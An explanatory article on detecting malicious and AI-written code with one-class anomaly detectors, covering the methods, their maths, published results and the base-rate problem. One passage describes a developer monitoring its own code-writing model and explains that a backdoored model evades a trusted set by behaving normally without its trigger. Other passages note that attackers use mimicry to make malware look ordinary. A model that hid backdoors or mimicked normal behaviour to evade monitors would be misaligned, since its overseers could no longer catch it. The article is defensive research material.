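# Detecting AI-generated malicious code with anomaly-based detectors

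## The problem: finding harmful code without examples of it

An anomaly-based detector learns what ordinary examples look like and flags whatever differs from them. Banks use such detectors on card payments, and network operators use them on traffic. A detector for malicious code is trained on harmless code, or on the behaviour of harmless programs, so it needs no examples of attacks. This matters more now that generative models can write working programs, including harmful ones.

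Malicious code is code written to harm the people or systems that run it, for instance by stealing data or leaving a hidden entry point. Insecure code has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

### Malicious, machine-written, unusual

People ask three questions about a suspect piece of code and often let the answer to one stand in for another. Is it malicious? Did a generative model write it? Is it unusual? The answers come apart easily. Here is a line that is unusual and harmless:

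```c
i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
```

This code comes from the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*, where it is one step in a fast estimate of 1/√x. Few programs contain anything like this step, which treats the raw bits of a number as an integer, halves it, and subtracts the result from a constant that looks arbitrary.

The next line is as ordinary as code gets:

```python
shutil.copytree("/home/ana/documents", "/mnt/backup")
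```

This line backs up Ana's documents if she set up the backup drive, but steals them if a stranger controls the drive without her knowledge. The text is identical in both cases, so no measurement of the text alone can distinguish them.

Machine-written code, meaning code that comes wholly or mostly from a generative model, is usually as dull as this:

```python
# Convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
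def celsius_to_fahrenheit(c):
    return c * 9 / 5 + 32
```

Analysts notice signs that AI wrote a piece of malware. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye, vice-president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, lists identically formatted comments on every function, log messages in uniformly good English and the occasional emoji. Compiling a program, which turns source code into a form the machine runs, removes the comments. Even when the signs survive, Kaye doubts that they help a defender much. In her view, an attacker's use of AI is interesting context, but "what matters is what the activity does on the target".

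An anomaly-based detector measures only how unusual code is, and code can be unusual in several ways. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) use cats to explain the differences. Among cats, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, because a different process produced it. A rare breed is an outlier, and a newly bred cat is a novelty. In code, these might be a program that steals data, the *Quake* line, and the first program that uses a new library. Ruff and colleagues point out that the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. A detector that flags the data-stealing program will therefore tend to flag the other two as well.

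### Three ways to detect malicious code

The oldest approach is the signature, a description of a known attack precise enough to match against new samples, such as a file's fingerprint or a telltale string of bytes. Textbooks also call matching signatures misuse detection, the term in InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview*. A good signature rarely matches harmless code, and a match lets the analyst name the attack. But someone must have seen the attack first, and a small change to the code can break the match. Attackers know this, and malware developers often submit early versions of their work to public detection tools, according to research cited in *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models.

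A supervised classifier is more flexible. It learns from labelled examples of harmless and malicious code, using features, which are measured properties of a sample such as its number of network calls. It can therefore catch a program that nobody has seen before, but only if the program resembles the malicious examples in the training data. Those examples rarely represent every way of being malicious, and some kinds of attack do not exist yet at the time of training. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Critical Review for One-class Classification* that nobody can collect labels for all possible classes.

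Anomaly-based detection does not use malicious examples. It usually relies on a one-class detector, which learns from a single class of code, normally the harmless one, and flags whatever does not fit. In principle, it can detect a new kind of attack as easily as an old one. But because it never learns what harmful code looks like, it will miss malicious code that looks ordinary and flag harmless code that is unusual.

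The value of that trade depends on how quickly past examples become outdated. This happens through concept drift, in which the data a detector encounters in use diverge from its training data. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes how malware drifts as its developers add functions, disguise their code and adapt it to new environments. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier periodically on a selection of new samples labeled by experts, which *Trident* calls effective but costly and slow.

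Language models alone do not solve the problem. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, converted Windows programs back into readable C code and had language models label each one benign or malicious. Extra training on curated examples of both kinds clearly improved a model's performance, but the trained model still did notably worse on newer malware.

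Generative models could speed up the drift by making variants easier to produce. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used language models, without any special training, to rewrite the source code of 10 Windows malware samples into 618 variants. In Gadget's *AI advances malware threat*, Sergey Lozhkin, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, expects attackers to adapt their tools faster as doing so takes less time and money. In advertising fraud, which relies on throwaway apps, Kaye used to see campaigns of tens of apps and now sees hundreds. None of this evidence measures how much faster a classifier becomes outdated, and a large family of variants may still share the features it relies on. But a method that doesn't depend on past attacks is appealing when new variants are so easy to produce.

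An anomaly-based detector can still become outdated, because harmless code also changes as programmers adopt new libraries and habits and as machines write a growing share of it. Ruff and colleagues warn that changes in what is normal cause problems for models of normality. The detector's owner therefore has to keep up with ordinary programmers instead of attackers, but ordinary programmers are not trying to evade the detector, and examples of their work are plentiful.

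### From user profiles to one-class learning

Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at SRI International, set out the standard form of the idea for computer security in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system. Her model uses the system's audit records to build a statistical profile of how each user or program normally behaves (login times, processor use, files read), compares new activity with the profile, and generates an anomaly record when the two differ too much. It was meant to work without knowledge of the particular system, weakness or type of attack. Denning included malicious code among her cases, suggesting that a virus might show up as a rise in how often programs on the system are rewritten.

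The statistical approach has a separate, older history. Hayashi and colleagues trace learning from one class to a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification", and the phrase "one-class classifier" to a 1989 conference paper by Hush on training neural networks with one class. Limited hardware held neural networks back in the 1990s. In the 2000s, the leading methods were support vector data description and the one-class support vector machine, two related methods that draw a boundary around the normal data. Versions using deep neural networks followed from 2017.

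In the same review, Hayashi and colleagues found that none of the nine top-scoring algorithms on a popular image benchmark for one-class detection was actually a one-class method. Each had either trained on outside data used as substitute anomalies or used a network already trained to distinguish many classes. The same problem applies to code. A large language model's training data may well include malware, so the success of a detector built on one does not show what learning from harmless code alone can achieve.

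The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) from NIST, the US standards institute, is still the published version. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalized it, and has since retired the draft.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The reference distribution is the population of normal examples from which a detector learns what is ordinary. In a slightly simplified version of Ruff and colleagues' notation, p(x) is the density of that population at a sample x, and x is an anomaly when p(x) is at or below a cut-off τ. The true p for code is unknown, so a detector has to estimate it from examples, or estimate only the boundary of the region where p(x) is above τ, which takes less data.

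Most detectors then report an anomaly score, a number that grows as a sample departs from the reference distribution. A common choice is s(x) = −log p(x), which is large where the density is small. The detector flags any sample whose score is above a set threshold.

The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags. An operator can set the false positive rate using only harmless code. To accept false alarms on 2% of harmless code, she places the threshold so that 98% of a fresh set of harmless examples score below it. Measuring the detection rate requires malicious samples, even though building a one-class detector does not.

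The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 harmless and 100 malicious samples, grouped into bands by anomaly score. The last two columns give the rates that result from setting the threshold at the lower edge of each band.

| Anomaly score | Harmless samples | Malicious samples | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 2% |
| 2 to 3 | 80 | 30 | 70% | 10% |
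| 1 to 2 | 200 | 20 | 90% | 30% |
| 0 to 1 | 700 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random malicious sample scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUROC here is 0.87, calculated over all 100,000 possible pairs of one malicious and one harmless sample, with pairs in the same score band counted as half. Despite this fairly high AUROC, the detector misses 60 of every 100 attacks at a false positive rate of 2%.

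### Why machine-written attacks might look normal

Anomaly detection assumes that normal data cluster in a small region and that anomalies are scattered outside it. Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods, including the one-class support vector machine, implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to appear anywhere.

This may not hold for code written by a language model. The model learned mostly from ordinary code and produces more of it, so its malicious code may fall in the crowded region, with conventional names and structure, even if nobody intends that. Attackers can also do this deliberately through mimicry, which means shaping a malicious sample so that its features match those of the reference distribution. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) notes that defenders can model normal data to catch previously unseen malware, while attackers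 can generate harmful data that look benign.

Kaye's list of signs also suggests this. It includes comments on every function and well-spelled log messages, which she says are normal in a professional codebase, and malware authors did not use to bother with the comments. An attacker who uses a model may therefore end up with code closer to the harmless reference than code he wrote himself. This is one analyst's impression, and Kaye adds that, as far as she knows, she has not analyzed malware written fully by AI in her current job.

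Ruff and colleagues call the hard case a semantic anomaly, which differs from normal data in meaning but looks similar on the surface. For example, an image of a dog with a coat like a white cat's can be closer to an image of that cat, pixel for pixel, than images of other cats are. Detecting such anomalies requires features that capture meaning, which are hard to learn without labels.

Some practitioners think this worry is misplaced. McBroom (2026) argues in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, an analysis for the security company Palo Alto Networks, that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", so tools that watch behaviour catch AI-written malware as they catch any other. The company sells such tools, and only 12 of the 405 samples in the study had turned up on computers it protects. The argument is still a good one against detectors that read only a program's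 text, because a program that encrypts every file on a disk does the same thing whether a person or an AI wrote it. The argument is weaker when the behaviour also looks ordinary, as with the line that copies Ana's documents.

### Two settings

The evidence available depends on who is inspecting the code. Defenders who inspect code from unknown authors, such as a company's security team or an app store operator, have little besides the program itself. They can read the source if it is available, examine the compiled file, and run it in a sandbox (an isolated machine) to watch what it does. They can't see the author's intentions, any AI model that helped write the code, or the instructions that model received. Their reference distribution has to cover all the harmless code that strangers might submit, so it is very broad, and attackers can test their code on public detection tools before submitting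 it.

A developer monitoring its own code-writing model sees far more, including the request, the code that came back and a record of any actions the model took. If the developer has direct access to the model, it can also read the activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) depends on this kind of access, because its test needs the trained model's parameters and a set of prompts known to be benign to compare with a new batch. The developer also already knows that a model wrote the code, and the reference distribution can be that model's usual behavior, which is narrower than all harmless software and much closer to the individual profiles Denning had in mind.

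The developer must make sure that the model's usual behaviour is harmless, which is difficult. Ruff and colleagues warn that undetected anomalies in the training data distort what a detector learns to treat as normal, and a model that already inserts malicious code into its everyday work would supply such data. One safeguard is a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. A model backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A trusted set is weak against backdoors because the model will behave normally on any set that lacks the trigger.

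## How a one-class detector scores a sample

Building a one-class detector takes four steps: choosing the features, fitting a model of the reference distribution to harmless examples, defining an anomaly score and setting a threshold. The choice of features limits the later steps, which use only the feature values and not the file itself. Two files with the same values therefore get the same score, even if their purposes differ.

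### From a file to numbers

Static features come from reading a file without running it. The simplest is a byte histogram, which gives the share of the file made up by each of the 256 possible byte values. A related measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of byte value i. Entropy is 0 bits when every byte is the same, between 4 and 5 for ordinary English text, and close to 8 for encrypted or compressed data. High entropy in a program's strings therefore suggests that they conceal something. A detector can also use the program's imports (outside functions it relies on, such as one that opens a network connection) and its syntax, such as how deeply it nests loops and conditions. Static features are quick and safe to collect, but a program's contents can be a poor guide to what it does.

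A learned embedding replaces hand-picked measurements with the output of a neural network, typically a list of several hundred numbers for each piece of code. Similar code ends up close together, but what counts as similar depends on what the network learned to do. A network trained to match functions with their descriptions may put two file-copying functions side by side even if one sends the copies to an attacker. A language model can also provide a score directly, through its perplexity on the code (a measure of how improbable the code is under the model), or its activations can serve as features.

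Runtime features come from running the program, usually in a sandbox, and recording the files it touches, the connections it opens and the other programs it starts.

### Sequences of system calls

A program can do little damage without system calls such as `open` and `read`, which request services from the operating system. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by the order of these calls. The idea came from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Earlier systems mostly profiled users, but Forrest and colleagues profiled programs that run with full administrator rights, which can do more harm and behave more consistently.

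The method records which calls follow which within a short window. Here is the paper's example of a normal trace, in which `mmap` maps a file or a block of memory into the program's address space and `getrlimit` looks up a resource limit:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

With a lookahead of three, the detector notes which calls come one, two and three places after each call:

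| Call | One later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose a new trace has `open` where the second `mmap` was:

```
open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

Four pairs in this trace are missing from the table. The first `open` is followed by another `open` three places later, `read` is followed by an `open` two places later, and the new `open` is followed by an `open` one place later and a `getrlimit` two places later. A trace of eight calls contains 18 pairs at this lookahead, so the anomaly score is 4/18, or 22%.

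Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages covering as many normal uses as they could. These messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 table entries with a window of six calls. When they compared normal traces of other programs with sendmail's table, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs did not match.

Attacks stood out much less. At a window of 11 calls, the mismatch rate was 5.2% for one attack on sendmail, between 1.7% and 5.3% for four runs of another, and only 0.3% for a third. An attack on the printing program lpr, measured against lpr's own table, reached 2.2%. The paper sets no threshold, and choosing one would probably have been hard, because a harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in an endless loop, produced a mismatch rate of 2.3%, higher than that of three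 of the seven successful attack traces. The paper also reports no false positive rate on real mail, since the researchers kept adding mismatches from normal messages to the table as they built it. In a 1998 follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji presented further evidence that short sequences separate normal from abnormal behaviour in several common Unix programs.

The method ignores the details of each call, including which file the program opens, so it would have trouble distinguishing a backup of Ana's documents from a theft of them. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss attacks that produce only normal sequences, such as grabbing a file just before a program restricts access to it. Later researchers showed that attackers could exploit this gap by mimicking normal sequences.

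### Distance from the average

Once a sample is a list of numbers x, a simple score is its distance from the mean m of the harmless examples. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies and for how the features vary together:

d²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the harmless examples. If the features are independent, the formula reduces to dividing each feature's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. If the harmless data follow a normal distribution, d² ranks samples in the same order as −log p(x).

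This invented example uses two independent features, the entropy of a program's strings and the number of network calls the program makes. Harmless programs average 4.5 bits and 2 calls, with standard deviations of 0.5 bits and 1 call. Sample A has 6.5 bits and 6 calls. Sample B, which is malicious, has 4.7 bits and 3 calls.

- A: ((6.5 − 4.5) / 0.5)² + ((6 − 2) / 1)² = 16 + 16 = 32
- B: ((4.7 − 4.5) / 0.5)² + ((3 − 2) / 1)² = 0.16 + 1 = 1.16

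If both features follow a normal distribution, 99% of harmless programs have a d² below 9.21. With the threshold there, the detector flags A and misses B. (Counts of network calls do not really follow a normal distribution, so in practice this cut-off would only be approximate.)

A threshold low enough to catch B would also flag 56% of harmless programs, because in this example the share of harmless programs with a squared distance above d² is exp(−d²/2). A more sophisticated algorithm would not help, because B lies among the harmless programs, and a detector that flags it must also flag every harmless program with the same two values.

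Adding features helps reliably only if they measure the harmful behaviour. Suppose B sends the user's saved passwords to a stranger. If the third feature is file size and B is half a standard deviation from the mean, its d² rises by 0.25 to 1.41, while the 99% cut-off for three features rises to 11.34. The detector still misses B. Suppose instead that the third feature is the number of password files a program opens before it connects to the network. If harmless programs average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and B opens three, this feature alone adds ((3 − 0.2) / 0.4)² = 49. B's d² is now 50.16, far above the cut-off. The detector could also catch B because of an accidental quirk, such as a rare compiler, but another password-stealing program might not share it. With the password feature, the detector would probably also flag a legitimate password manager.

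Mahalanobis distance typically fails when harmless code forms several groups. If half of the harmless programs make no network calls and the other half make about 40, a program that makes 20 is close to the mean and gets a score near zero, although it resembles neither group.

One remedy is to give each group its own centre. *MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) does this with embeddings of files from 25 known malware families. Its detector treats a sample as known if it falls within one standard deviation of at least one family's mean, and as new otherwise. This limit is tight, because about 32% of a normally distributed group falls outside it. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.911, but for distinguishing new malware families from known ones, not malicious code from harmless code. The result is also hard to trust, for two reasons. According to the abstract, the method needs no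 out-of-distribution data for training, but the training set includes some. The same figure of 0.940 also appears as a false positive rate in one table and as a detection rate in another.

### Drawing a boundary around normal code

A detector can also skip the density and learn only where the normal region ends. The one-class support vector machine first maps each sample to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat plane can correspond to a curved boundary in the original features. It then looks for the plane, given by w and b, that is as far as possible from the origin while most of the harmless examples stay on the far side:

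minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the plane, n is the number of examples, and ν limits the share of examples that may fall short. The resulting anomaly score is

s(x) = b − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where k measures the similarity of two samples, often as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), and αᵢ is the weight of harmless example i. A sample scores high when it resembles few of the examples that carry weight.

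The usual difficulty is choosing γ. If γ is too large, the boundary shrinks around individual training examples, and the detector flags harmless code it has not seen before. If γ is too small, the boundary becomes a single smooth region that includes the gaps between groups of training examples. Testing on new harmless code reveals a boundary that is too tight, but finding one that is too loose requires malicious examples.

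Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the harmless examples in the smallest possible ball, with centre a and radius R:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The score is ‖φ(x) − a‖² − R², which is positive outside the ball. With the similarity measure above and matching settings, SVDD and the one-class support vector machine produce the same boundary. SVDD is sensitive to undetected malicious files in the training data. A large C heavily penalizes leaving any example outside the ball, so the ball can expand to include a few such files and the empty space around them. Both methods also need much more computation as the training set grows, because they compare every training example with every other. For 15,000 files, that is more than 100 million comparisons.

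In Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, a neural network f learns the mapping instead of taking it as given. The score is the squared distance from a fixed centre c, and training adjusts the network's weights W to bring the harmless examples close to that centre:

s(x) = ‖f(x; W) − c‖²

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

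The last term, with strength λ, keeps the weights small. A network can achieve a distance of zero by producing c for every input, which gives malicious code a score of zero too. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, call this hypersphere collapse. Designers can make it less likely by restricting the network, for instance by removing the constant terms that would let it produce c regardless of the input. Even without a full collapse, training pushes the network to ignore differences among harmless programs, and some of the information it discards might have exposed an attack.

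### Isolating samples with random splits

An isolation forest uses neither distances nor densities. It builds many decision trees, each from a random subset of the harmless examples. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value, until every example is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Unusual samples tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so the score depends on the average number of splits h(x) that a sample goes through:

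s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here E[h(x)] is the average of h(x) over all the trees, and c(n) is the expected number of splits for a subset of n examples, which is about 10.2 for 256 examples. A sample that takes 4 splits on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

Because each split uses only one feature, the method has trouble with unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose large programs make many network calls and small ones make few. A small program that makes many calls is odd, but neither its size nor its number of calls is unusual on its own, so several splits may need to fall in the right places to isolate it. Irrelevant features make this worse. If only one of 1,000 features reflects the harm, random splits will rarely use it.

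### Rebuilding the sample

Reconstruction methods compress a sample, rebuild it and measure what they got wrong. An autoencoder does this with two neural networks, an encoder e that turns the sample into a shorter code and a decoder g that turns the code back into a sample. The score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − g(e(x))‖²

The detector works only if the network is bad at rebuilding code that isn't harmless, and training it only on harmless code does not guarantee this. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical technique that the survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) places in the same family, shows why. Suppose every harmless program in the reference data opens between 1 and 20 files and overwrites each one. On a plot of files opened against files overwritten, these programs all lie on a straight line. PCA with one component learns that line and can rebuild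 any point on it. Ransomware that opens and overwrites 50,000 files is also on the line, so PCA rebuilds it perfectly and its score is zero. A measure of distance from the mean would catch it easily.

Neural autoencoders can fail in a similar way. Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders can rebuild anomalies accurately by interpolating between groups of normal data or extrapolating beyond them, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) starts from this finding. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) demonstrates failures on tabular data and real images, and argues that they are more than rare edge cases.

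Other reconstruction methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces artificial samples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. GAN training can be unstable. If the generator never learns to produce some kinds of harmless program, it will rebuild them badly, which causes false alarms.

Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing (2025), in *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection*, applied a GAN to malware. CBiGAN adds an encoder so that the generator can rebuild a given sample, and a penalty for inconsistency between the encoder and the generator. In simplified form, its score is

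s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖D(x) − D(x̂)‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt sample, D(x) is the discriminator's internal representation of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

The detector works on pictures of files. To make each picture, Wijayasiri and colleagues assigned a colour to each of the 16 hexadecimal digits and laid out the file's digits along a curve that keeps neighbouring bytes close together. They trained the detector on 3,798 harmless Windows programs and tested it on 1,266 harmless and 5,410 malicious ones. The malicious programs came from a collection covering 214 malware families. They also trained and tested the method on PDF files from Contagio, a public collection.

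| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Windows programs, original CBiGAN encoder | 0.667 |
| Windows programs, deeper encoder | 0.816 |
| Same, but with pictures of the instructions only | 0.616 |
| Deeper encoder, 15,000 harmless training files | 0.864 |
| PDF files | 0.837 |

The best version averaged 0.860 over three training runs. The detector did poorly with instructions alone, even though they are the part of a program that does the harm. It seems to rely heavily on the rest of the file, such as its data and layout.

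The baselines come from other papers. Wijayasiri and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 from a study by Shaukat and colleagues, who combined image networks with a one-class support vector machine but tested on different malware. Gu and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine on the JavaScript inside PDF files from Contagio and reported 96.9% accuracy and a 3.2% false positive rate. Much of that accuracy may be due to the choice of feature. In their data, 97.5% of the malicious files contained JavaScript, compared with 4.3% of the harmless ones, so flagging every PDF with JavaScript would have worked about as well.

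The CBiGAN figures may somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Wijayasiri and colleagues kept the model version with the highest AUROC on the test set, although the best model had a similar AUROC of 0.857 on a separate validation set. The harmless test programs came from the same web crawl as the original training set, while the malware came from a malware-sharing site, so the detector may also have picked up differences between the sources.

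Even if the results are taken at face value, the detector isn't ready for practical use, because it has to flag more than 40% of harmless programs to catch 95% of the malware. On three of nine malware families from an older Microsoft collection, the best version of the detector had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that it tended to rate the malware as more normal than harmless programs. Its AUROC was 0.925 on one version of the Kelihos family and 0.314 on another. The main malware collection dates from 2008 to 2023, so most of it probably predates the common use of language models to write code.

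### What detectors assume about anomalies

All of these methods assume something about where anomalies lie, even though they learn only from harmless examples. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this assumption explicit. It applies the cut-off τ to h(x), the density of normal data relative to a background distribution μ, so changing μ changes which samples count as anomalies. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform over the feature space.

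Choosing a uniform background also means choosing a scale for the features, and that scale can change which samples look more anomalous. Suppose 20% of harmless programs make between 1 and 10 network calls and 80% make between 10 and 1,000. On a linear scale, the lower range is much denser, with about 2.2% of programs for each possible number of calls compared with about 0.08% in the upper range. On a logarithmic scale, the lower range covers one factor of ten and the upper range covers two, so the densities are 20% and 40% per factor of ten. A program with 5 calls is now in the sparser region, even though the data are the same.

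Steinwart and colleagues also show that finding the low-density region is equivalent to ordinary classification. Take harmless samples, mix in artificial samples drawn from μ, and let the harmless ones make up a share q = 1/(1 + τ) of the mixture. The probability that a given sample x is one of the harmless ones is

P(harmless | x) = q·h(x) / (q·h(x) + 1 − q)

This is above ½ exactly when h(x) is above (1 − q)/q, which equals τ. The detector is in effect a supervised classifier with an invented malicious class, and μ is a guess about what malicious code looks like. Some image-based detectors make this guess explicit by training on synthetic anomalies.

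A uniform background may be a bad guess for machine-written malicious code. In the worst case, the malicious code's features have the same distribution as those of harmless code. The right background μ is then the reference distribution itself, so h(x) equals 1 everywhere and no threshold can separate malicious code from harmless code.

Collecting more harmless code does not solve this. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied when a detector can learn to recognise samples from outside its training distribution, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extended the analysis. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the data grow. The algorithm must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of normal and anomalous data under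 consideration, without knowing how common anomalies will be.

If every combination is possible, detection is not learnable because harmless and malicious code can overlap. Learning would require a single rule that makes almost no errors on harmless code, as flagging nothing does, and almost none on malicious code, as flagging everything does. But when the two kinds of code share feature values, as B does with many harmless programs, every rule misclassifies some of the shared cases. The best compromise depends on how common attacks are, which a detector cannot learn from harmless training data.

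Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions never overlap, if the detector comes from a family of rules with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension). In supervised learning, the same limit normally makes learning possible. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Files of limited length meet this condition, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible files of just 100 bytes, so a guarantee that needs enough examples to cover the harmless ones is of little practical use. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

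These are worst-case results, and they do not predict how a particular detector will perform on real code. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can differ from one case to another. It is still not enough that normal and anomalous data don't overlap, but detection becomes learnable if they are always more than some known distance apart, or if they don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. With a known minimum distance, a detector can accept any sample within that distance of a harmless example and flag the rest. As examples accumulate, they cover more of the normal region, and the false alarm rate falls toward zero. In the two-feature example, there is no such gap around B, because harmless programs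 surround it. Counting the password files moves B away from most of them, but a password manager may still be close.

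## False alarms, rare attacks and results in practice

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches most attacks and rarely flags harmless code. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the malicious files and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real.

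Researchers usually test detectors on collections with a much larger share of malware. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless files, the same detector would raise about 90 true alarms and one false alarm, so about 99% of its alarms would be real. The result differs only because the base rate, the share of files that are malicious, is higher.

### The base-rate calculation

Let r be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real, which researchers call precision:

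precision = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Half of the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when the false positive rate is f = r·d / (1 − r). In the example, this rate is 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. The table shows the results at other false positive rates if the detector still catches 90 of the 100 malicious files.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
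|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A better detection rate helps much less. If the detector caught all 100 malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 8% to 9%. The hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.87, which caught 40% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2%, would raise 40 true alarms and 1,998 false ones on these files.

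Axelsson (1999) applied this calculation to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

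Axelsson then considers a small office network that produces a million audit records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million are signs of an attack. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false positive rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real at best, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care about the alarms by then.

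In 1999 Axelsson described the required false positive rate as perhaps unattainable. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds the qualifier "in some cases". Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective, and a network under heavier attack would have a higher base rate. But he saw no reason for the problem to ease, because faster computers produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to grow at the same pace.

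Because malicious files are rare, nearly all the files that a detector doesn't flag will be harmless, even if the detector is useless. In the example with 100,000 files, the share is 99.99%, but it would still be 99.9% for a detector that never flagged anything.

### Why few anomaly detectors reached deployment

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detection when researchers had published so much on it. The title refers to the assumption behind many machine learning systems that the training examples cover everything the system needs to recognise. A spam filter comes close to meeting this assumption because its developers have plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has to recognise attacks without examples of them, and Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is much better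 at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding anything new.

Sommer and Paxson also point out that errors do more harm in detecting attacks than in recommending books. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common. Even a correct alarm may be hard to use, because the analyst learns only that something is unusual, not what happened or what to do about it. They call this problem the semantic gap.

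Poor test data made it hard to know which detectors worked. Researchers had few public datasets of realistic network traffic, and many relied on artificial data from the late 1990s. Sommer and Paxson did not conclude that anomaly detection was hopeless, but advised researchers to target a narrow type of attack, choose features clearly connected to it and study the false alarms closely.

Their paper is about network traffic, but the same problems arise with code.

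### A week of npm packages

npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, provides a real test at a base rate close to the invented one. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, ran a system called Amalfi on all 96,287 package versions that developers published there in one week of summer 2021. They found 95 malicious versions, about one in 1,000, and npm removed all of them.

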